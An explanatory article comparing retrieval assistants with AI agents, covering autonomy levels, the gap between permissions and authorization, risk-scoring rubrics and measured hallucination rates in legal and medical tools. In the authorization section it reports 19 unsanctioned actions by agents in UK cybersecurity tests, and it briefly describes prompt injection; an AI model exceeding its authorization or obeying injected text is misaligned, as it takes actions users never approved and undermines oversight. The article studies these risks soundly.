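# Retrieval Assistants and AI Agents: How Autonomy Changes Safety and Oversight

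## What is a retrieval assistant, and what makes a system an agent?

A retrieval assistant is a system that answers questions by searching a set of documents and writing a reply based on what it finds. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing each step based on earlier results. Many agents can also change things outside themselves, for example by editing a file, updating a database or making a payment. Both kinds of system contain a large language model (a "model" for short), which is software trained on a large amount of text to produce text. They differ in what is built around the model. A programmer fixes a retrieval assistant's steps in advance (search, read, answer), while in an agent the model's output determines what happens next.

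The distinction matters for safety because a person can read a retrieval assistant's text before deciding whether to act on it, whereas an agent may already have acted. The boundary is not sharp, though, and there is no consensus definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA finds that most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

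### The retrieval pipeline

A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is limited to what was in its training data. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) wrote that such a model cannot easily expand or revise its memory, offers little insight into where an answer came from, and may "hallucinate", or produce fluent statements with no basis. They connected the model to a searchable store of text and called the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

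A hypothetical hospital has loaded its clinical guideline on blood thinners into a retrieval assistant. A patient stopped taking her blood thinner before an operation, and her doctor asks the assistant when she can restart it. Producing the answer takes five steps, and the first two happen before anyone asks a question.

1. The software splits the guideline into short passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut every Wikipedia article into blocks of 100 words, which gave them 21 million. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, suggest 300 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), with some overlap between neighbors and with headings and tables kept whole. The last point matters in a hospital. A chunk that gives a waiting time but has lost the heading "minor surgery" is worse than useless.
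2. A smaller model, the encoder, turns each chunk into an embedding: a long list of numbers, or vector, that works like a position on a map, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The software stores these vectors in a database built for fast similarity searches.
3. When the doctor's question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the database returns the chunks that lie closest. Lewis and colleagues measured closeness by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Many systems then sort the hits again with a slower, more exact model. van Duijn and colleagues recommend re-ranking the top hundred and keeping six to twelve.
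4. The software places those passages in the model's input, next to the question and any standing instructions, such as a demand for citations.
5. The model generates an answer.

In symbols, the last step is

*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ)

Here *q* is the question, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the *k* passages the search returned, and *y* is the answer. *p*(*y* | *q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ) is the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, given that question and those passages. The sign ~ means that the system draws its answer from those probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce different wording, and occasionally different content.

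The original system was more elaborate. Instead of putting all the passages into one input, it made a separate prediction from each and combined them:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a passage, and the sum runs over the *k* best passages. Each passage's prediction counts in proportion to *p*(*z* | *x*), the weight the search component gives that passage. Later systems mostly use the simpler form.

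Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written using retrieval and the other without it. They found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of cases and less factual in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the document store, without retraining the model. If a guideline is revised, the hospital can therefore replace the old chunks and keep the same model.

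But the formula does not force the answer to agree with the passages. Both the passages and what the model learned in training shift the probabilities. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. This is useful in a quiz, but in the hospital it means that a sentence about dosing can come from somewhere other than the hospital's guideline and look no different on the screen. The degree to which the retrieved documents support an answer is usually called groundedness.

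The pipeline is also rigid. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it cannot decide whether a search is necessary, judge whether the results are good enough, rephrase a failed query, or combine the results of several searches. If the search returns a passage about patients with artificial heart valves, and the doctor's patient has none, the model still answers from that passage because it cannot request another. But this rigidity also makes the system easy to check, since a reviewer only has to read one question, one set of passages and one answer, which takes a few minutes.

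### The agent loop

An agent replaces the fixed sequence with a loop. The model receives a goal and writes down an action. Other software carries the action out and returns the result, and the model, with that result now in its input, writes down the next action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop its best-known early form. At step *t* the agent has a context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

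in which each *o* is an observation (something the agent has received) and each *a* an action it has taken. It picks the next action, *a*ₜ, according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives every available action a probability in view of the history so far. The new idea in ReAct was to count "thoughts" among the actions. A thought is a piece of written reasoning. It changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context and so influences later steps.

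Yao and colleagues tried this on questions that required facts from Wikipedia. Besides thinking, their model could search for an article, look up a phrase within it, or finish with an answer. They capped runs at seven steps for questions that drew on two or more passages and at five for checking factual claims. On the claims, the agent was right 60.9% of the time, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without search. On the multi-passage questions it did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%. The errors were more revealing than the scores. In a sample of failures that the researchers read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked without search, and for none when it worked in the loop. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of the loop's failures, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and in another 23% the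 search returned nothing useful.

A later paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputed the explanation for ReAct's success. In household tasks in a text-based game, the gains came from how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not from mixing thought and action, and small changes such as synonyms could undo the gains. This is a fair objection to a prompting technique, but it applies much less to the loop itself, since developers now usually train models to reason and plan instead of relying on a few examples.

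The loop has four parts that the retrieval pipeline lacks. In the invented hospital, the doctor could give the same case to an agent, with the goal of getting the patient back on her blood thinner.

The first is planning, in which the model breaks the goal into smaller tasks: find out which drug she takes and what operation she had, check that her kidneys are working well enough, consult the guideline, write the order, and tell the patient. It may revise this list as results come in.

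A tool call is a request by the model to run a piece of software. The model produces only text. The harness, the program wrapped around the model, reads that text and executes any requests in it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic model as a model plus a harness. So what an agent can do depends at least as much on its harness as on its model. The harness enforces the agent's permissions, meaning what the system is technically able to read, change or send. Permissions can be wider than authorization, which is what the user has allowed. For example, the hospital agent's account might be able to open every record on the ward, even though the doctor asked about one patient.

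Memory is the third addition. The harness keeps the history of the run and feeds it back to the model at each step, so a laboratory value that the agent misread early in the run is still in its input when it drafts the order. Some systems also store information between sessions.

Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule because, unlike a pipeline, it has no built-in last step. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), which aims to systematize research on agents and retrieval, includes both a "stop" action that the model can choose and a maximum number of steps. British government guidance, *AI Insights*, recommends firm termination criteria because a system that keeps refining its own work can reinforce its errors or drift around the objective without converging.

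A run's trajectory is its full record, from the instructions through every tool call and result to the final output. The retrieval assistant's trajectory is short, while the hospital agent's might have dozens of entries.

The hospital is invented, but *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence* (Mendoza Bolivar and Satzer, 2025), a guide for pediatric providers, describes a similar retrieval assistant and a similar agent. The retrieval assistant uses a consensus statement to answer a cardiologist's question about aortic surgery. The agent handles a patient whose heart tracing shows a prolonged QT interval, a warning sign for a dangerous rhythm. It opens the chart and finds that the patient is taking the antibiotic azithromycin. It then finds in a reference source that the drug carries this risk, searches for an alternative, and checks its candidate, doxycycline, against a second source.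 According to the guide, an agent with the right interface could also order the medication change after the provider carefully reviews it.

### Agentic RAG

Agentic RAG lies between the pipeline and the full agent. In the narrow sense of the term, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and how often, but it can only search and answer. Usage varies, and Mishra and colleagues also let their version call other tools.

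Mishra and colleagues define agentic RAG as having a control policy that chooses among searching, reasoning and stopping based on everything gathered so far. Searching more than once is not enough. Some early designs searched at regular intervals, such as after a set number of words, whether or not the model needed more information. Others, which Mishra and colleagues group under "active" RAG, search when the model's confidence in its next words drops below a threshold. Such a system fills gaps as it writes but cannot go back and correct what it has already written. Mishra and colleagues require four properties of an agentic system: it must run in a loop with feedback, compose its queries from what it has found, treat the search engine as an optional tool, and keep a working memory throughout. In the hospital, a system would be controlling its search in this sense if it recognized the heart-valve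 passage as irrelevant, discarded it and searched again under the patient's actual condition, but not if it always searched the guideline three times. The four properties do not guarantee stability or safety, as Mishra and colleagues note.

In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this control makes in practice. They compared an agent that could only search or answer with an "enhanced" pipeline, in which fixed modules decide whether to search, rewrite the query and re-rank the results. They scored the retrieved documents from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing relevant ones near the top. The agent did better when it was free to rewrite queries, averaging 55.6 across four collections against the pipeline's 52.8. Using further searches to improve the results was less successful. The agent searched again in only about 10% of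 cases, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. On the two collections used for this test, it scored 43.9, below both the enhanced pipeline (49.5) and a plain pipeline with no extra modules (45.5). The researchers left out the two larger collections because the agent would have needed more than seven days on each.

The agent was inconsistent in deciding whether to search. It was nearly perfect on questions about finance and English grammar, but its recall fell to 49.3% when it had factual claims to verify. A pipeline that always searches has a recall of 100% on this measure, so the low figure means that the agent skipped about half of the searches it should have made, although Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute it to needless searching. Skipped searches are more worrying than needless ones for anyone supervising such a system, because an answer written without a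 search can read exactly like one written with it. These results come from one implementation, and a stronger model may well search more persistently, but they are a reason not to assume that a system with a loop will use it well.

### What each system can read, decide and change

For the invented hospital, the three designs compare as follows.

| | Retrieval assistant | Agentic RAG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
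| Can read | The doctor's question and the passages from one search of the guideline | The question and the passages from as many searches of the guideline as it makes | The question, the guideline, the patient's record and her laboratory results |
| Can decide | What the answer says | Also whether to search, with which words, how often, and when to stop | Also which tools to use and in what order, what dose and date to put in the order, and what to tell the patient |
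| Can change | Nothing | Nothing | The record, by adding a draft order; the patient's own behavior, by sending her a message |

Of the agent's two changes, the message to the patient is harder to undo than the draft order. A doctor has to sign the order and can delete it instead, but the message reaches the patient at once, and she may have taken a tablet before anyone notices that the date was wrong.

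The table also separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy, a distinction that IMDA makes and the word "agent" tends to blur. Action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do. Autonomy, which comes in levels, is how far the agent proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps. Either can grow without the other. The hospital could give its agent read-only access to the record and no way to contact patients, and the system would still be an agent because the model would still choose its own steps. A programmer could also write a fixed sequence, with no loop, that searches the guideline, fills in an order and messages the patient every time. That system would have almost no autonomy but could still do harm.

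Reading also carries risks. Each additional source may contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, a problem called prompt injection.

### Mixed designs and product labels

Real products rarely fit one column of the table. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* defines a "workflow" as a system in which the programmer's code determines the path, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* explains that the two can be combined, with a workflow fixing the overall route and an agent acting freely within a single step. A hospital might fix the order of steps (check the record, consult the guideline, prepare the order, wait for a signature) but let the model decide how to carry out the first two. IMDA reports that most agentic systems in companies are hybrids of this kind,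 combining deterministic rules with some autonomy.

Vendors use the word "agent" for both kinds of system, so the name does little to distinguish them. Microsoft's *Get started with agents in SharePoint* describes "agents" that function as retrieval assistants. They answer questions about documents on a company's internal site, using only content that the person asking has permission to see. Microsoft's *What are agents?* also uses the word for systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by helping to fulfill sales orders. Agents at the far end of the range have an ordinary computer with a browser as their main tool. They can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, so even an agent with a short list of tools may be able to take a very wide range of actions.

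*AI Insights* expects traditional RAG to stay in use alongside agentic RAG because it is fast, cheap and good enough for many purposes. Anthropic advises developers to add complexity only where it demonstrably improves results. A hospital comparing two products would therefore learn more from each system's tools, the permissions for each tool and the points at which the system waits for a person than from whether it is marketed as an assistant or an agent.

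## How much autonomy does a system have, and which added functions raise the risk?

Once the hospital has listed a product's tools, its permissions and the points where it waits for a person, it still has to judge the risk. People often treat capability, autonomy, permissions and authorization as one property when they do this. The four tend to grow together, because a developer with a better model has reason to give it more tools and more freedom, but each can change while the other three stay fixed.

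### Four properties that can change separately

Capability is how well a system can perform a task, autonomy is how independently it works, permissions are what its software lets it do, and authorization is what its user has allowed. A change in just one of these properties might look like this for the hospital's agent.

| Property | A change that leaves the other three alone |
|---|---|
| Capability | The hospital installs a better model, which more often notices that weak kidneys call for a lower dose |
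| Autonomy | The hospital removes the step at which the agent shows the doctor its plan and waits for a reply |
| Permissions | The IT department narrows the agent's account from every record on the ward to one doctor's patients |
| Authorization | The doctor tells the agent to draft the order but not to message the patient, whom she will phone herself |

The change in the last row does not alter the software. The messaging tool still works, and the doctor's wish exists only as a sentence in the model's input. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in finance, where a research agent can construct a valid request to a broker even though it is not authorized to place an order. Instructions can steer a model, but they do not create an enforceable boundary on their own. This gap has already caused trouble outside hypothetical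 cases. UK researchers reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in permissive cybersecurity tests that involved real external systems, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

Cutting an agent's permissions to match its authorization is hard because the user states a goal and the agent works out the steps. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that the agent's plan determines which data and tools it needs, and that the plan changes as the work goes on. They describe two ways of writing the same report from approved records. One agent drafts it locally, while another sends the records to an outside analysis service. Even if an administrator gave the second agent only the permissions its plan requires, those permissions would be too broad, because the first plan produces the report without disclosing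 the records.

Permissions also allow more than the user asked for. Wei and Xiong trace how a restriction such as "send this summary to Alice" becomes a credential for sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. Each check passes, but none enforces the original restriction. In the hospital, "tell this patient her restart date" could become permission to send any message to any patient. Wei and Xiong would instead define an agent's authority as a set of effects allowed for one task: what it may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. They have specified this model formally but have not yet measured how it performs in use.

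Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that access to a document need not include authority to send it on. A doctor who lets an agent read laboratory results, for example, has not agreed to let it paste them into an outside translation service. Zhou and Zhang also single out approval, an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens what the user has granted. An approval step lowers autonomy, because the agent has to wait, and settles authorization for that action.

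### Five levels, named for the user's role

The best-known scale of autonomy for AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. In the paper's example, the agent and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The agent has a model that can operate a computer and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

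| Level | User's role | What happens in the example | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request | The user controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
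| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user about the plan, the literature and the references | The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back for logins, for a missing access key and for sign-off on the report's format | The user answers when the agent is blocked or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the full report, including data analysis and charts | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

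The hospital's retrieval assistant belongs at level 1, since the doctor asks, reads and acts. The hospital's agent is harder to place because one run can contain steps at different levels. The draft order waits for a signature, as at level 4, but the agent messages the patient without anyone's approval, which is closer to level 5. Averaging the two levels would hide the more important step, which is the unapproved message.

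A higher autonomy level does not always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can do little harm because it can only call a calculator. They also compare a level 5 agent that earns money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to do the same, and conclude that the risks are similar if the user simply clicks. A level 4 agent must also recognize which actions are consequential enough to bring to the user, and it may not do so reliably.

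Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and setting, so adding a tool that could alter a database would require a renewal. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks with no help. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would let a user approve actions, then give advice, then collaborate, until it passed. The least help it needed to pass would determine its level.

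This test is a sensible start, but it partly blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability. An agent that needs help because its model is weak can end up at the same level as one that asks for help because its developers wanted it to. In that case, logs of who intervened and why would be more informative than the level. Ordinary benchmarks are no substitute, since *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that even a broad public leaderboard covering nine agent benchmarks measures specific capabilities, such as solving programming problems, and not the components of autonomy. An agent's level can also change, because users may give it more autonomy as they gain experience with it.

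### Scoring what each function adds

A system's level of autonomy doesn't describe most of what the system can access or affect. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) tried to cover the rest in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July, using twelve dimensions drawn from existing laws, standards and security guidance. An assessor gives the system 1, 2 or 3 points on each dimension. The last column below shows the scores Liu and colleagues gave a typical "knowledge assistant", their name for products such as a chatbot that answers questions from a company's internal documents.

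| Dimension | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Knowledge assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts, and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task | One department or function | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or modifies content | Executes transactions | 1 |
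| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user | A team | The enterprise or the public | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Runs fleets of agents | 1 |
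| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Combines data across sessions or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained output | Several controlled outputs | Many tools or external routes | 1 |

The assessor then adds up the points, takes the average and notes the highest single score. A system is low risk if every score is 1, medium risk if the highest is 2, and high risk if any score is 3. Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale also makes a system high risk, whatever its other scores, and levels 3 and 4 raise a borderline case from low to medium. An average of 1.5 or more makes a system at least medium risk, but as it stands this rule has no effect, because any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier. Averaging therefore cannot help to separate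 medium from low, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. Apart from the provisions on autonomy levels, the highest score alone sets the tier.

The knowledge assistant has ten scores of 1 and two scores of 2, because it remembers the conversation and reads internal documents:

(10 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 12 = 14 / 12 ≈ 1.17

Its highest score is 2, so it is medium risk. Suppose that the company now lets the same assistant execute transactions, such as refunds to customers, and changes nothing else. Action authority rises from 1 to 3:

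(9 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 12 = 16 / 12 ≈ 1.33

The average has risen by only 0.17 on a 1-to-3 scale and is still below 1.5, but the assistant is now high risk. For a medium-risk system, Liu and colleagues recommend controls such as a kill switch, limits on the model's behavior and closer monitoring. For a high-risk system, they add measures such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the system. In practice, other scores would probably rise too, because a refund goes through a payment system and can be hard to reverse.

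Other added functions can have the same effect. A knowledge assistant that remembers users between sessions and handles regulated data scores 3 on both persistence and data sensitivity. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, agents that call outside services score 3 on system reach and data egress, and total 25, an average of 2.08. None of the seven system types they scored rated as low risk. Under this rubric, memory within a session is enough to put an ordinary chatbot in the medium tier.

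### What the scores are worth

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive, and mention that Britain's National Health Service adopted software that listens to medical consultations despite the software's high-risk features. They reply that no number of low scores should offset one high score. This seems right for the assistant that issues refunds, because a wrong payment is no safer if the assistant supervises no other agents.

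The rule can underrate a system with many moderate exposures, which can combine into a serious one. A system that scores 2 on all twelve dimensions would average 2.00 and stay at medium risk. The rule also puts very different systems in the top tier. If doctors type patients' details into the hospital's retrieval assistant, it scores 3 for handling regulated data and is high risk even without tools. The agent that drafts orders and messages patients is also high risk, so the hospital would have to compare the two sets of twelve scores to see any difference.

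Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, took the opposite approach and built their method around a weighted average. They score an action from 0 to 1 on each dimension, in each context where it applies, and combine the results:

γ = 100 × (Σ *u*·*s*) / (Σ *u*)

Here *s* is the score on a dimension, averaged over contexts, *u* is the weight of that dimension, and γ runs from 0 to 100. In AURA's sample thresholds, the system approves an action automatically if γ is below 30 and refers it to a person if γ is 60 or higher. The refund case shows that an organization that relied on γ alone would miss a change in risk. If ARC's scores of 1, 2 and 3 are converted to 0, 0.5 and 1, with equal weights, γ rises from about 8 to about 17, which is still in the range for automatic approval. The conversion is rough, since AURA rates single actions and ARC rates whole systems. As a safeguard, Satta Chiris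 and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions. This second number rises from about 37 to about 62 out of 100, and they recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the spread is high.

Both methods turn judgments into scores, which are not measured failure rates. Liu and colleagues concede that assessors may score the same system differently, and their own examples show this. They describe "transaction agents" as executing purchases and payments, yet give them 1 point for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises. This gives a total of 15, an average of 1.25 and a medium risk tier. With 3 points, which seems to be the correct score under the rubric, the total would be 17, the average 1.42 and the tier high. In AURA, language models produce many of the scores and people review some of them, so model errors can also affect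 the assessment.

ARC's dimensions cover autonomy and permissions thoroughly, but they also leave out capability and reliability. An agent that gets one dose in five wrong would receive the same scores as an otherwise identical agent that gets one in ten thousand wrong. The dimensions don't record whether the user authorized the actions that the software permits, either. And since the points are ranks, the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3, which makes the average hard to interpret even as a summary.

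The scores are more useful for comparing a system with its own earlier version, though they don't predict how often it will fail. If the same assessor rescores the hospital's agent whenever it gains a tool, a new data source or a longer memory, the scores will show which exposure has grown. A jump to 3 is a good reason to pause and review the change.

### Autonomy and disclosure in real products

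In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, first published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues applied the five levels to 30 prominent products. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, then screened them by hand. Their criteria would exclude a pure retrieval assistant. A product had to reach at least level 2, pursue a broad goal by making three or more tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and adapt to new tasks. It also had to show some sign of impact, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming.

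The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each product from public sources and did not test the products themselves. They found a clear pattern in the levels:

| Type of agent | Number | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs them, 3 to 5 once deployed |

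Individual products can fall outside these typical ranges. ChatGPT Agent, a chat product that can also operate websites, spans levels 2 to 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Staufer and colleagues warn that when one chat window both answers questions and acts on the web, users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, operates at levels 4 to 5 and proceeds on its own once it has a task.

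Enterprise agents raise a different problem because the customer helps set their level of autonomy. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default. But agents that start automatically, for example when a database entry changes, can run in the background without approval. Although a person was closely involved in configuring such an agent, nobody may be involved when it acts. Four of the 30 products execute tasks autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

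Developers do not disclose more safety information for more autonomous products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 13 products with "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of these disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Across all 30 products, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each product and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of missing entries was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents, which have the lowest levels of autonomy.

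Many developers publish safety information about the underlying model. Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, objected that behavior critical to safety also depends on the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. The four-way distinction supports the same point, because tests of a model mainly measure capability, while the developer or the customer sets autonomy and permissions afterwards, in the harness.

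The figures count only what companies have published, and a company may run tests it doesn't publish. They describe the market on December 31, 2025. Some details will already be out of date, since 24 of the 30 products had launched or received major agentic updates within the previous two years. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry before publication, and received substantive comments on four of the 30 entries.

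## What can go wrong when a system only looks things up and answers?

Even a retrieval assistant that changes nothing can give wrong answers, and researchers have measured how often this happens in law and medicine. An answer can be wrong because the right document is missing or out of date, the search returns the wrong passage, the model misreads a correct passage, or the model adds a claim that no passage supports.

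### Where each error enters

Suppose that last month the invented hospital lengthened the wait before restarting a blood thinner from one day to two, but nobody replaced the old chunks. The assistant finds the old passage, repeats it accurately and cites it, so the answer is wrong even though every part of the pipeline worked as designed.

Keeping documents current is harder in law, because a court can overrule a case without changing its text. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a preliminary test in which the research tool Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The tool cited a real case that was still valid but described the old standard.

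A current guideline doesn't help if the search misses the relevant part. The paragraph on when to stop a blood thinner before surgery shares most of its words with the paragraph on when to restart it, so the search may return the wrong one. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge the top 16 passages retrieved for each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a licensing exam. Only 21.8% of the passages contained a fact that an adequate answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, included some of this material in its answer.

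Misreadings are harder to notice. Suppose the search finds the right paragraph, which sets a wait of two days, or three for patients at high risk of bleeding. The doctor has said that her patient is at high risk, but the model answers "two days". A quick look at the source would seem to confirm this, because the paragraph contains those words. Kim and colleagues found a similar real case, in which GPT-4o described 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and did not examine which dose was safe. In law, Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's research tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had decided.

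Finally, the model may add something that isn't in the source. The guideline paragraph covers only timing, but the answer also tells the doctor to give half the usual dose for the first week. Users can cause this error by asking a question that contains a mistake. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) includes a question about how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accept a false premise like this one and base their answer on it.

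Software can compare an answer with the passages it is based on, which should catch many misreadings and added claims. But an answer that accurately repeats an outdated or irrelevant passage will pass this check even if the answer is wrong.

### Measured error rates

Vendors of legal research tools had advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In the best-known test, run between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 preregistered questions to three commercial tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Two of the tools hallucinated on just over one in six questions, and the third, Westlaw's, on one in three. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse, so the tools were an improvement but not a cure. LexisNexis released a new version soon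 after the test, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Newer products have done better, at least when compared with people. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 US legal research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored 78% to 81% for accuracy on the questions they could answer, and all four beat a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. People who do this research without an assistant also make mistakes. But vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, and none of the three tools from the 2024 study was included. The specialist products cited better sources than ChatGPT overall. They did worse only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because they often search closed databases while ChatGPT searches the open web.

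Das and colleagues looked at individual claims within answers. They analyzed eight test systems, each of which combined one of two search methods with one of four models, on 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, meaning one that the evidence contradicted or did not support. Most of the faulty answers had only one such claim. The system that paired GPT-5 with a keyword search shows why even a very low error rate per claim is a problem. On the GDPR, only about 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but its average answer contained about 18 claims. If errors struck claims independently, the chance of at least one in an answer would be

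1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ ≈ 0.24

Nearly all sentences were right, but 20% of the answers measured contained at least one wrong sentence. A reader who trusts each sentence because most are right will accept those errors.

These rates also depend heavily on who is asking. The same system had a hallucinated claim in 8.3% of its answers to the original questions on the civil code, the best result of the eight, but in 33.8% of its answers to 71 new questions written by an outside legal expert. Das and colleagues also sorted their original questions by who might ask them, which is relevant to public services. With the small Llama model and a keyword search, 26% of answers to lawyers' questions about the civil code contained a hallucinated claim, compared with 80% for citizens' questions. GPT-5 with the same search did better on the citizens' questions (3%) than on the lawyers' (12%). There were only 35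 citizens' questions, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The labeling is also doubtful, because a stricter count of contradicted claims is sometimes higher than the broader count that should include it.

Kim and colleagues tested whether retrieval helps at all in medicine, a question many evaluations skip, by running the same models with and without it. Experts judged 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval, but only 62% with it. Models using retrieval also left out facts they had included without it, especially when the search failed to find support for them. The researchers then added two steps, one that rewrites the query and one that filters out irrelevant passages. On medical exam questions, all nine models they tried did better with these steps than with plain retrieval, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did slightly better with no retrieval.

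A likely reason is that strong models have already learned most of what is in medical textbooks, so the retrieved passages add little and the irrelevant ones mislead. The hospital still has reason to use retrieval, because last month's change to a local guideline won't be in any model's training data, and benchmarks rarely test that sort of knowledge. Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing the assistant with the same model without retrieval, on questions from the intended use, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, search method or documents change.

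### A clinical assistant that did well

A team largely from the Mayo Clinic built an assistant that answers patients' questions after surgery. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model Virtual Assistant* that it handled 98.4% of 250 core queries correctly. It answered 196 of 200 clinical questions to the satisfaction of physician reviewers and correctly declined or escalated the other 50 queries, which were off-topic or emergencies. The four failures were incomplete answers, such as general advice that left out warning signs. In a set of 750 queries that included rewordings, an automatic check put the rate of unsupported content at 4.4%.

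The system's design partly explains its good results. Physicians selected the content, which was patient handouts on 20 common topics, so the search had few irrelevant passages to return. The software also compared each sentence of a draft with the retrieved passages before showing the answer. Kim and colleagues' systems searched a much broader medical collection.

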